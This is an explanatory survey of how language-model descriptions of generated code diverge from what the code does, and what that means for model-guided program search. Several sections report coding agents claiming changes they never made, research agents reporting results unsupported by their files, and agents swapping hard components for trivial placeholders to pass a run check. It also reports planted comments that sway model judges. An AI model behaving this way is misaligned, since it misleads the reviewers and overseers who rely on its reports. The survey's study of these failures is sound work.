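# When a language model's description of an algorithm does not match the code, and what this does to model-guided search

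## What role do descriptions play when a language model searches for programs?

In LLM-guided program search, a large language model (LLM) writes candidate programs, a piece of code called the evaluator runs and scores each one, and the scores shape what the model writes next. Researchers have used this method to find mathematical constructions, scheduling rules and faster numerical routines. Many newer systems also ask the model to describe what each program does, whether in a few sentences of prose, a comment in the code, or a concept label, which is a short name for a technique such as "simulated annealing". Some systems then use the descriptions to group programs or to decide which ones to build on.

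The basic loop does not check descriptions, because the evaluator takes only the program as input. A program with a false description can therefore earn a high score, and the description is then stored with that score. A description gap is a difference between a description and what the program does when it runs.

### The search loop

Circle packing is a convenient example of the loop, and several of the systems below use it as a test. The aim is to place 26 circles of any sizes inside a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluator, which runs a candidate program, checks that the circles it returns fit, and reports the sum of their radii.

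In each turn of the loop, the system picks one program, the parent, from the archive of programs evaluated so far. The rule for picking it is called parent selection. The system puts the parent's code into a prompt along with the task and, usually, some other programs and their scores. The model writes a modified version, the child. The evaluator then runs and scores the child, and the system stores the result.

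*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) gives a formulation of this search that is general enough to cover most existing systems. A program x receives a score y = E(x; C), where E is the evaluator and C the task. The archive is a list of triples (x, y, b), where b holds features of the program, and the search samples parents from a probability distribution over that list. Descriptions enter through b, which a designer can compute from the program's behaviour or obtain by asking the language model to list the concepts the program uses.

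The early systems did not use such a list. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) credits two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, with establishing the approach in its current form, although others had already used language models to mutate code. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, which rewrote one short function inside a fixed program. Each prompt showed the model two earlier versions in order of score, and the model wrote the next. FunSearch grouped programs by their scores on each test input, favoured groups with high scores, and favoured shorter programs within a group. This grouping is a behavioural measure, meaning it is computed from what a program does when run. After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch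 found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs succeeded.

AlphaEvolve extended the method to whole files of code and needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had used millions. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues used it to find a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. They also raised the best known sum of radii for 26 circles from 2.634 to 2.635. Google now offers the system as a commercial service, described in Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists open-source counterparts, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

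AlphaEvolve's model writes prose as well as code. In one illustrative output, it writes a paragraph arguing that an image classifier is too small, then gives the edits that enlarge it. But scores from running the code are the main guide for the search, and Novikov and colleagues argue that this lets the system largely avoid hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes make. Their argument is a good one about the programs, but it doesn't cover the descriptions. The evaluator will catch a false claim that a program packs circles well, but it will miss a false claim about how the program packs them, because it only scores the result.

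### Why designers add words

Program text has no useful notion of distance, because changing one word can produce a different algorithm, and two programs with no line in common can carry out the same idea. Leleu and colleagues start from this problem. They argue that the programs a model writes have no clear locality or smooth variation for a search to exploit, so most systems fall back on generic methods driven by the score. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SEAEVO*, similarly criticize archives that hold only code and scores. Such an archive can count ten rewrites of one idea as ten discoveries, or discard a weak first attempt at a promising idea because a polished version of a stale one scores higher.

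A score alone is not enough to tell why a program does well. A circle-packing program may do well because it starts from a good layout, because it improves a bad layout efficiently, or because it happens to use a good step size. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 search runs from four systems and found that this ambiguity matters in practice. On mathematical tasks, they took programs from the middle of a run, froze their structure and tuned only the numerical constants, allowing 24 calls to the evaluator per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score. For these programs, much of the late improvement that would look like discovery on a score curve could be achieved by adjusting constants.

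Descriptions could help with both problems. Two programs that share no code can both be described as using a "hexagonal starting grid", and that description might explain why a program got its score. Descriptions are also shorter than code. When the system of Luo and colleagues shows the model other programs for inspiration, it includes their descriptions and scores but not their source code, which makes that part of the prompt ten to a hundred times shorter.

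FunSearch shows how a correct description can help a search, though in this case people described the program. While working on a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one of the discovered programs and noticed that it treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. They checked that the object it built had the corresponding symmetry, then restricted the search to symmetric objects. The program had raised a lower bound in combinatorics from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202. Designers who include descriptions in the search loop hope to automate the discovery of such patterns, but the check that followed is easier to leave out.

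There is also some reason to be cautious about how much descriptions help the search. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The pattern held in all four systems, including GEPA, which uses natural-language lessons to guide its edits.

### One program, four kinds of gap

The following invented program packs circles, and each of its faults is common. The model that wrote it labelled it "simulated annealing", "cooling schedule" and "iterative optimisation".

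Simulated annealing is a search method that makes a small random change at each step and computes Δ, the resulting change in the score. It keeps every improvement, and it keeps a change for the worse with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. A move that lowers the sum of radii by 0.01 has an 82% chance of acceptance when T is 0.05, and about one chance in 22,000 when T is 0.001. Accepting worse moves early on lets the search leave arrangements that no small change can improve but that are far from the best. A greedy search, which never accepts a worse move, gets stuck in the first such arrangement it reaches.

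The invented program starts its circles on a hexagonal grid, then at each step nudges one at random and lowers T by one per cent. It should keep a move if Δ ≥ 0 or u < exp(Δ/T), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, but the model has written "and" instead of "or". A worse move fails the first condition, so the program never accepts one. Any other move passes both conditions, because exp(Δ/T) is at least 1. The program is therefore a greedy search, although it uses the terms of annealing. Greedy search from a good starting grid can pack circles tolerably well, so the program's score may not arouse suspicion.

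"Simulated annealing" is a spurious concept here because it appears in the label set but the program does not use it. Greedy search and the hexagonal grid are missed concepts, which the program uses but the label set omits. A single wrong name often causes both errors because it replaces the right one.

"Iterative optimisation" would accurately describe almost every program in a circle-packing archive, so it is nearly useless for helping a search tell them apart. This failure is easy to overlook because the description would pass a check for accuracy. Leleu and colleagues had this problem when their opening prompt contained too little information about the task. The model produced overly generic concepts, and the search stalled.

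Whether the label "cooling schedule" is true depends on whether one judges by the program's text or its behaviour. The program contains a line that lowers T, but T never affects which moves the program keeps, so the program would return the same circles under any schedule. Behaviour matters more than text for a search meant to find out what produces good scores.

Real programs contain milder mismatches between description and code. In the AlphaEvolve program that found the 48-multiplication method, a comment describes a step that "encourages exploration by randomly replacing values". The code does replace values at random, but only after it has computed the reconstruction used in the main error term. The replacements therefore affect some secondary penalties but not the main error.

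### Plans and readings

A model can write its description before the code, as a plan, or afterward, to explain what the code does. Evolution of Heuristics, a 2024 system that many later ones build on, has the model write the description first. The system of Luo and colleagues does too. Its model diagnoses the parent program's weakness, states a strategy, and then writes a program to carry it out. The archive stores the strategy as the model stated it before writing the program.

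Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design*, had the model describe each program after writing it instead of before, because they thought that hallucination could leave a plan and its code unrelated. A second, shorter call to the model summarises the finished code in up to three sentences. Leleu and colleagues also extract their concept labels from the finished program.

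A model can describe a program before writing it, as a plan, or afterwards, by reading the code. A plan becomes inaccurate if the model makes a mistake while implementing it. For example, a model that plans to write simulated annealing might type "and" where the acceptance test needs "or", leaving the plan unchanged. A model that reads the finished program can also misinterpret it. The program still has a variable called temperature, an exponential and a cooling line, and a model that relies on these cues will report simulated annealing just as confidently. A careful reader could still catch the error, unlike a model writing a plan before the code exists. How often models read that carefully is an empirical question.

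Readings are not better for every purpose. If the archive records a correct reading, such as "greedy search", the record is accurate but no longer shows that the model was attempting annealing, or that changing one word would make the code perform it. When a plan and a reading disagree, the two together give more information than either alone.

Comments inside the code can be either, and they can also become outdated. In the same AlphaEvolve program, the comment "Increase scale slightly for better exploration" sits above code that multiplies the scale by 0.2. The comment one line higher, about using a smaller scale, is correct. The program's changes took 15 rounds of mutation, so the incorrect comment may be left over from a version in which it was true. The program still found a record result.

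### Three questions about one label

Asking whether "simulated annealing" is a good description of the invented program runs together three questions with different answers.

One question is whether the description matches the code. We can answer this by reading and running the program, without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. In the example, the description does not match the code.

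Another question is whether the description is true of the reasoning that produced the code. It may well be, if the model was working from a standard annealing template and got one word wrong. A description can also easily match the code but misreport the reasoning. For example, a model might copy its parent's loop almost unchanged and then report that it chose greedy search because the problem has few dead ends. It would have named the method correctly but made up how it arrived at it. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how closely an account matches the process or program it describes, so anyone who claims that descriptions are faithful needs to specify which they mean.

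A false label can still predict a program's score. Suppose the archive holds 20 high-scoring programs, 12 of them labelled "simulated annealing", and 40 low-scoring programs, 6 of them with the same label. The label then appears on 60% of the high-scoring programs and 15% of the low-scoring ones, so a search that compares the two rates, as the one built by Leleu and colleagues does in a more refined form, will learn to favour it. This would happen even if none of the 18 labelled programs used simulated annealing. For example, the model might tend to attach the label to programs that start from a hexagonal grid, and starting from that grid might raise their scores.

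That may be good enough for choosing parents, because when the search picks programs with the label, it gets programs with the grid and does well. Using the label as an instruction is riskier. The same system also adds lines to its prompts of the form "Try to incorporate concept v", where v is a concept's name. If the model responds by adding real annealing to a program that has no grid, the search is trying a change for which its archive contains no evidence.

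## Can a language model say accurately what a given piece of code does?

A search that takes its labels from finished programs depends on how well a model reads code. Researchers have mostly tested this outside any search, on short programs whose behaviour they can control. Newer models do much better than older ones on these tests. However, the scores often don't separate false descriptions from vague ones, and most of the tests measure whether a model can say what a program computes, while a search usually needs a description of how the program computes it.

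### Changing the code to test the summary

In mutation testing, programmers put small faults into working code to see whether their tests catch them. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, adapted this method to evaluate descriptions of code. They had a model summarise a program, made a small change to what the program does, and had the model summarise the new version in a fresh session. The model passed if people comparing the two summaries could tell what had changed in the code.

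The prompt was always "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", and the researchers turned off random variation in the model's output. They changed the code by removing, duplicating or reordering lines (statement changes), altering a constant or a parameter (value changes), or altering an arithmetic or logical operator, such as ">" to "<" (decision changes).

The study covers 624 evaluations on 62 programs. In 324 of these, GPT-4 read altered versions of 12 Python programs, which the researchers had produced with GPT-4 and edited by hand. It passed on 76.5% of the changes to single functions, 33.3% of those to single classes and 28.4% of those to programs with several classes. It passed on only 17.3% of the changes to programs that also used multithreading, where several parts run at once. The type of change and its position in the file made no statistically significant difference.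 Two people independently judged every pair of summaries and agreed on 96.6%.

The other 300 evaluations tested both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on 150 programs, which were three altered versions of each of 50 programs written by people. GPT-4 passed on 49.3% and GPT-5.2 on 85.3%. The gain was largest for decision changes, where the pass rate doubled from 44% to 88%. GPT-5.2 did worst on statement changes, missing 12 out of 50, compared with 4 out of 50 for value changes.

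The study's GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, so its 17.3% on multithreaded programs is probably a poor guide to current models. There is no newer figure, because Khatib and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 only on the human-written programs. Most of those are single functions, which the researchers call a best case. AlphaEvolve and similar systems edit whole files, so GPT-5.2's 85.3% may be too optimistic for them. Also, only one person judged the summaries.

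Length may also explain part of GPT-4's decline on complex programs. The programs it passed on had a median length of 60 lines, and those it failed on had a median of 116. A summary of a long program has to leave more out, and the prompt didn't ask for any particular level of detail. GPT-4 may therefore have read some of the altered lines correctly but not mentioned them.

### False summaries and vague ones

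In one of the study's examples, the function `get_min` takes a min-heap, a list arranged so that the smallest item always comes first, and returns the first item, `heap[0]`. The researchers changed this to `heap[-1]`, which in Python means the last item. Given the heap [1, 3, 2, 7, 5], the original returns 1 and the altered version returns 5. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element, which is false for the altered one.

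The other example involves union-find, a data structure that records which items belong to the same group. Each item points to a parent, and an item that is its own parent is the root, which represents the whole group. The function `find` follows the parents up from item i and returns the root. The researchers replaced `return i` with a bare `return`, so the function still reaches the root but then returns Python's empty value, `None`, which breaks the rest of the program. In both summaries, GPT-4 wrote that `find` locates the root of the group recursively and that an item that is its own parent is the root. Neither summary mentioned the returned value.

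Khatib and colleagues regard the second union-find summary as accurate but not detailed enough, and they count it as a failure because no reader could recover the change from it. But a function that returns nothing arguably hasn't "found" the root, so deciding whether a summary is vague or false takes some judgement. The researchers describe both kinds of failure but don't count them separately, so we can't say how many of GPT-5.2's 22 failures were false statements and how many were omissions.

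For a search, a false label is usually worse than a vague one. If the archive records that a program uses annealing when it does not, the program goes into the wrong group and distorts what the search learns about annealing. A vague label only fails to separate programs that differ. *ReFEree* (2026), a method for finding statements in a summary that conflict with the code, does not assess completeness, on the grounds that a false statement can mislead a developer however thorough the rest of the summary is.

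The pass rate can also overstate accuracy, because a model passes if its summary reflects the one altered detail, even if the rest is wrong. More than 48% of GPT-5.2's passing summaries included wording such as "bug" or "incorrect". The test programs mostly follow standard algorithms, and the changes often break them in obvious ways. Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may succeed by noticing departures from a familiar pattern, without reasoning deeply about what the new code does. Noticing departures would help less in a search, where the interesting programs depart from the standard method and still work.

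Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, measured the correctness of summaries by running code. They gave a model the summary of a function, along with the function's name and inputs, and had it write the function again. They then ran the original function x and the rewritten function x̂ on a set T of automatically generated inputs. The correctness of the summary is the share of inputs on which the two outputs agree:

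correctness = |{t ∈ T : x(t) = x̂(t)}| / |T|

On 500 Python functions, summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.88 and those by Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.87. Phi-3.5 Mini, a much smaller model, reached 0.82. Dristi and Dwyer also scored abstraction, meaning how far a summary avoids implementation details. They had three models write nine versions of the function from the summary and measured how much the versions differed. Most recent models scored low on abstraction, between 0.25 and 0.50. Gemini's summaries in particular often went through the code step by step, unlike the vague description in the union-find example.

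These correctness scores can be too high or too low. A model that sees the name `is_palindrome` may write the right function from a poor summary, and a mistake in the rewriting can lower the score of a good summary. The scores also can't detect a wrong description of the method when the outputs agree, which is more serious for search because a concept label is supposed to name the method. If a summary described a merge sort as a quicksort, the rewritten program would still sort correctly and the summary would score 1.

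Having another model read the code and the summary and judge whether they match would take less work than running the code. Dristi and Dwyer tested this on 84 pairs of summaries for which two people agreed about which was more correct. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a higher score to the summary people preferred in 60% of pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51%, compared with 96% for the score based on running code. Ties counted against the models, so 51% does not necessarily mean that Gemini performed at chance level. Still, the result suggests that even a recent model's reading of the code is a weak check on another model's summary.

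### Familiar algorithms

Many of GPT-4's false summaries correctly described the textbook version of the program. When Khatib and colleagues deleted the line `j += 1` from a merge sort, GPT-4 still described the index as increasing. They also changed the measure of fullness that determines when a hash table grows, from size divided by capacity to size multiplied by capacity, but GPT-4 still described a division. It seems to have recognised the algorithm and filled in the usual details.

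GPT-4 sometimes noticed when code differed from the standard algorithm. When researchers made merge sort split its list at one third of its length instead of one half, GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and said what the code should have been.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar fixed association in Google's Gemma-3-27B. In *Would this change your answer?*, they looked for surprising answers from models, then edited the prompts and sampled new answers to find the causes. In one case, Gemma was reading code that a decompiler had recovered from a compiled program. It explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, but the expression was a by-product of the decompiler. Gemma gave the same explanation when it saw the expression without the surrounding code, so the explanation didn't depend on that context.

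The same tendency could lead a model to overlook the one wrong word in the invented annealing program.

### Names

Another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that names can cause errors. A JavaScript function called `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The names suggest a range that ends near 10, and Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers changed only the parameter names, to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. They chose this one function because the model got it wrong, so the experiment shows that names can cause such errors but not how common they are.

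Text inside the program can have the same effect. In one of the mutation study's programs, a function printed customers' names and wallet balances. The researchers changed it to print the contents of each customer's shopping cart but left the label "Wallet: " in place. GPT-4 still described the output as wallet balances.

Names can also help a model describe code. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in Python classes without changing their behaviour. GPT-4o's score for summarising the classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code. Without names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game.

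That line-by-line description may have been entirely true. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and it gave higher scores to summaries that captured the code's purpose, so the drop largely reflects summaries that missed that purpose. Removing the names made little difference on competition programs, whose variable names are typically one or two letters long, and GPT-4o's score fell from 73.4 to 70.1. The model could apparently recognise a standard algorithm from its structure alone.

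*Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) suggests that some of the loss caused by random names is avoidable. Random names lowered the summary score of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters by 15.2%. A model of the same size that also received a graph of the code's structure lost only 0.3%.

Misleading names are a harder test than missing ones, because they suggest a wrong answer. Le and colleagues had models predict the output of complex classes with names that implied the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.7% for Qwen3-Coder, from 76.6% to 71.1% for GPT-4o, and from 90.0% to 88.8% for DeepSeek V3. Part of the drop may occur because the original names help models recall memorised answers. When the researchers gave programs new inputs, models sometimes answered with the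 output for the old inputs. Llama 4 Maverick did this on nine competition programs with their original names but only three with misleading names.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares the effects of meaningless and misleading names in code, but only on small models. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters predicted outputs correctly 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. In an earlier study that gave the same programs to 50 students, the most experienced group did no worse when the names were misleading.

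There is less evidence about the strongest recent models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on two JavaScript programs, a physics simulation and a route-finding algorithm. On readable code, the model corrected misleading names in every test, for example by following the signs in the arithmetic. These were single exploratory runs, but they suggest that the large effects seen in GPT-4o and Gemma may not occur in newer models on short, readable programs.

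The result was different when Guzmán Lorenzo scrambled the code and asked the model to restore it to a readable form. A force that pushed points apart was named `attraction`, and the model kept that name in every run with the basic prompt. But in 15 of 17 runs where it kept at least one wrong name, it also described the actual operation correctly in a comment or in its prose. Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in 12 runs. Asking it for a fresh implementation instead reduced the error to 20% of runs on the physics program and to none on the route-finding program.

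The model could evidently work out what the code did and still leave a false name in it. If something similar happens in a search, the archive could end up with a correct description beside code that contains a misleading name, and the next model to modify that code would see the name. Guzmán Lorenzo scored the comments alone and knew which names were false, so the figure of 15 out of 17 should be treated with some caution.

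### Comments and other superficial cues

Comments can mislead a model more directly than names because they state what the code is for. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on models' judgements of whether a program is correct. They collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect human solutions to beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages. They removed all the comments and asked six models whether each program solved its problem. Then they made one of six changes that don't affect a program's behaviour, and asked again.

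The table gives GPT-4o's results for Python. An unaffected judge would have the same figures in every row.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Self-declared correctness: a comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Authority: a comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Reverse authority: a comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
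| Misleading task: comments that misdescribe the code's purpose | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Variable change: names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| Illusory complexity: an added function that never runs | 77.7% | 67.2% |

The misleading comments had a large effect across models and languages, moving accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for signs of a beginner, 4.3 for random names and 3.1 for an unused function. A comment declaring the code correct moved LLaMA-3.1-70B's accuracy by 24.7 points. Claims of expertise had smaller and less consistent effects.

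More unused code made the judge more lenient. With eight unused functions added, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89.3% of correct Python programs, up from 79.7% with none, but rejected only 46.7% of incorrect ones, down from 63.5%. When Moon and colleagues told this model to write test cases before judging, the average shift fell from 8.4 points to 4.1 on incorrect programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. But its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

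The experiment concerns verdicts, so it doesn't show how often a false comment leads to a false description. But a model has to work out what the code does to give either one, and a comment about the code's purpose seems at least as likely to affect a description as a verdict. Searches also produce false comments without anyone planting them, such as the AlphaEvolve comment about scale.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and the size of the effects may have changed since. Guzmán Lorenzo also planted false comments and other irrelevant text in the physics simulation. In all seven tests, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the added text as dead code or an attempt to manipulate the model, and its analysis did not change. However, an obviously planted comment may be easier to dismiss than one that was true a few edits earlier.

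### Naming the algorithm

Concept labels require a model to name a technique, and few experiments have tested that directly. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, compared the algorithm labels in models' reasoning with the tags on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each problem has one or more tags, such as "greedy" or "dp" (dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems). For a problem with tags A and a set R of labels that appear in the model's reasoning, the researchers recorded

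- a match if A and R have at least one label in common
- an error if R contains any label outside A.

The same answer can count as both a match and an error. Suppose a problem's only tag is "greedy", and a model writes that dynamic programming would be too slow but a greedy method will work. Its reasoning counts as a match because it mentions a greedy method and as an error because it mentions dynamic programming, even though the model has analysed the problem correctly.

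GPT-4.1 had the highest match rate and the highest error rate when it solved problems from scratch. These were 22.5% and 29.3% for Python, and 38.1% and 49.8% for C and C++. The researchers also gave models a human solution to analyse and revise, which is closer to describing existing code. GPT-4.1's rates for Python then fell to 16.4% and 23.2%.

The low match rates reported by Xu and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that models have a low ability to analyse algorithms. They are weak evidence about how accurately a model would label a program it was given, because a Codeforces tag describes a possible way to solve the problem, not the method in a particular program. If a model correctly named the method in a solution that used an untagged approach, the comparison would record an error. Some tags, such as "implementation", are also words that a model is unlikely to write even when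 its program fits them.

*Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could identify which algorithm a piece of code implements, which is closer to what model-guided search requires. It reports that models rely on names in the code to some extent but still identify most implementations correctly when the names are removed. Accuracy improved when a program first checked the code's structure and discarded unlikely candidates, which also cut the number of requests to the model by 72% to 98%.

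That result makes it unlikely that models label programs from names alone. But recognising merge sort is easier than noticing that code resembling merge sort no longer sorts. The most revealing errors in the mutation study involved slightly broken code like this, and a search that repeatedly edits its own programs will produce a lot of it.

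## Does code written by a model do what the model says it does?

When a model describes a program it wrote, it can use its plan as well as the code, but the plan helps only if the code follows it.

The largest studies of such descriptions come from ordinary software projects, where coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands) explain their changes to maintainers. Studies of automated research are smaller but closer to LLM-guided program search, because the model builds something new and a score determines what it tries next.

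### Pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. It comes with a title and a description, which the maintainers read before they decide whether to accept the change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on public projects. They gave each one a consistency score between 0 and 1:

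s = 0.3·s_scope + 0.4·s_file + 0.3·s_task

The first term measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. The second measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions are the kinds that changed, so a description that mentions new tests scores lower if no test file changed. The third measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix.

Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and used the labels to set the threshold for a bad score at 0.61. In the hand-labelled set, 74% of the pull requests below the threshold were misaligned, and 55% of all the misaligned ones fell below it. In the full collection, 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below the threshold, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

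The researchers then labelled another 374 low-scoring pull requests, for a total of 974. They judged 432 of these to be partially or wholly misaligned and sorted them into eight types. The most common, at 45.4%, was the "phantom change", where the description claims a change that the code does not contain. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it contained generic or placeholder text. These percentages are shares of the 432 hand-labelled cases, which include partial mismatches, and do not apply to the 406.

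Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. An association remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. Much of the raw gap comes from one agent, Copilot, so it may not mean that maintainers notice false descriptions and reject them. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates work out at about 62% and 82%.

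Many of Copilot's mismatches may be unfinished work. Phantom changes made up 74% of them. The researchers advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes, and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent writes its description as a plan and then stops early, the description will list changes that were never made, which are phantom changes.

### What the 1.7% measures

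The 1.7% is a rate of severe mismatches in everyday software work, and it is a poor guide to how often a model misdescribes a new algorithm. The score counts partially aligned descriptions as aligned, and it missed 45% of the misaligned pull requests in the hand-labelled set, so even the rate of severe mismatches is probably higher. More importantly, the formula does not depend on how the code works. The invented annealing program from earlier would score well if its description were a suitable length and mentioned the right files. Most of the pull requests also add features, fix bugs or update documentation, which rarely requires a new method that a model could misname.

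The rate of mismatch can vary widely with how a mismatch is defined. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) cites earlier work that found hallucinations in about 20% of generated commit messages, the short notes saved with each code change.

Pham and Ghaleb compared agents with people, using 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. For individual commits, they had a model write a message from the code change alone, then measured how similar in meaning the real message was. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For whole pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages, and agents scored slightly lower than people, at 0.86 against 0.88. They conclude that agents describe single steps well but are worse than people at summarising a whole change. The evidence for the second claim is thin, because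 the difference is small and the comparison doesn't involve the code, so an agent that made the same false claim in its commit messages and its description would score well.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compares descriptions with code, but only for pull requests that maintainers had accepted. Agents' descriptions matched their code as well as people's did, or slightly better. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people.

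These results make it unlikely that agents' descriptions are much further off topic than people's. They can't show that the descriptions are true, because a false description of a sorting function is still about sorting. Gong and colleagues tried using a similarity score of this general kind to detect mismatches. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled set were correct.

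*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, which found seven recurring kinds of misalignment between agents and developers, including one in how agents report progress. Most of the problems caused extra work and reduced trust but did no damage. When the record shows that a problem was resolved, the user usually had to correct the agent explicitly, and an automated search has no user to do this.

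### Placeholders that take the blame for an idea

Camyla is an automated research system that designs neural networks for medical image segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or a lesion in a scan. It writes a proposal, has coding agents implement it, trains the resulting network and uses the score to decide what to try next. In *Camyla*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they saw in this loop. A coding agent may replace a complicated component with something trivial. The program runs but scores poorly, and the system can't tell from the score alone whether the idea failed or was never implemented.

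Their worked example concerns the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted region A and the correct region B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The best existing network scored 0.7142, where a perfect outline scores 1. One proposal was "adaptive tokenization", which divides the image according to how complex each part is. The first implementation used a fixed grid instead and scored 0.6095. Recording this result in an archive under "adaptive tokenization" would make it look like good evidence against a technique that the program did not use.

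Camyla has a step meant to prevent this. After a disappointing trial, a separate diagnostic agent receives the proposal, the code and the history of earlier attempts. It must suggest five improvements, at least one of which addresses a component in the proposal that the code omits or oversimplifies. In this case it reported that the coding agent had heavily simplified the core ideas while debugging. Two further attempts also did not fully implement the proposal and scored 0.5376 and 0.6602. The next attempt estimated the complexity of each region from changes in brightness, divided the image accordingly, and scored 0.7988. A later version scored 0.8191.

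For all three proposals that the system tried on this dataset, the first implementation took a shortcut and scored below the existing network. The system fully trains a program only if it first completes a short training run without crashing. Judging from one diagnostic report, the agent simplified the design to pass this test. Checking that a program runs therefore creates some pressure to replace difficult components with easy ones.

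The example illustrates the mechanism clearly, but its scores are uncertain. The test set had only eight images, and the improvement over the existing network was not statistically significant (p = 0.195). The rise from 0.7988 to 0.8191 came after a minor fix that left the network's design unchanged, so a difference of 0.02 can arise without a new idea. The jump from 0.6095 to 0.7988 is much larger, but the agents had changed other things in between, and even programs that faithfully implement the same idea can differ widely in score.

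Gao and colleagues also ran four other agent set-ups on 26 datasets and counted how often each one clearly departed from its plan. The best, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, did so on 4 datasets, and the worst on 14. They report zero for Camyla "by construction", because its design is supposed to keep the code consistent with the proposal. That is a weaker claim than a measured zero, since Camyla's logs contain the shortcuts described above. Removing the diagnostic step reduced the average gain on five datasets from 1.85 to 1.02 percentage points, but this experiment removed all the varied suggestions together, so it doesn't isolate the value of comparing code with proposal.

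Code can also score well while containing a placeholder. An early network for the optic disc scored 0.7682, beating the existing one, but the audit found that three of its components were simplified versions of what the proposal described. A search that credited the full components with this score would be drawing conclusions about components it hadn't tested. Before Camyla writes up a successful method, it compares the proposal with the final code once more and changes the description to match the code. A search could correct the descriptions in its archive in the same way.

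Some placeholders are harder to spot than a fixed grid. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways in which a research agent's report can differ from its code. In one of them, the code contains a module that the program bypasses or never calls, so someone who checks only whether the named module is present would miss the problem.

The frequency of such problems seems to depend heavily on the agent. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents produce 117 computer science papers and checked each paper by hand against its code and logs. The reported results did not match the experimental files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The researchers treat failure to carry out the plan as a separate problem, so these percentages concern false results more than misnamed methods. A reader can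 learn little about such mismatches from the text alone. An automated reviewer that saw only the papers gave those by Claude Code an average score of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for rejected and accepted human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewers that also saw the code and logs scored them 0.85 lower.

### One description, several programs

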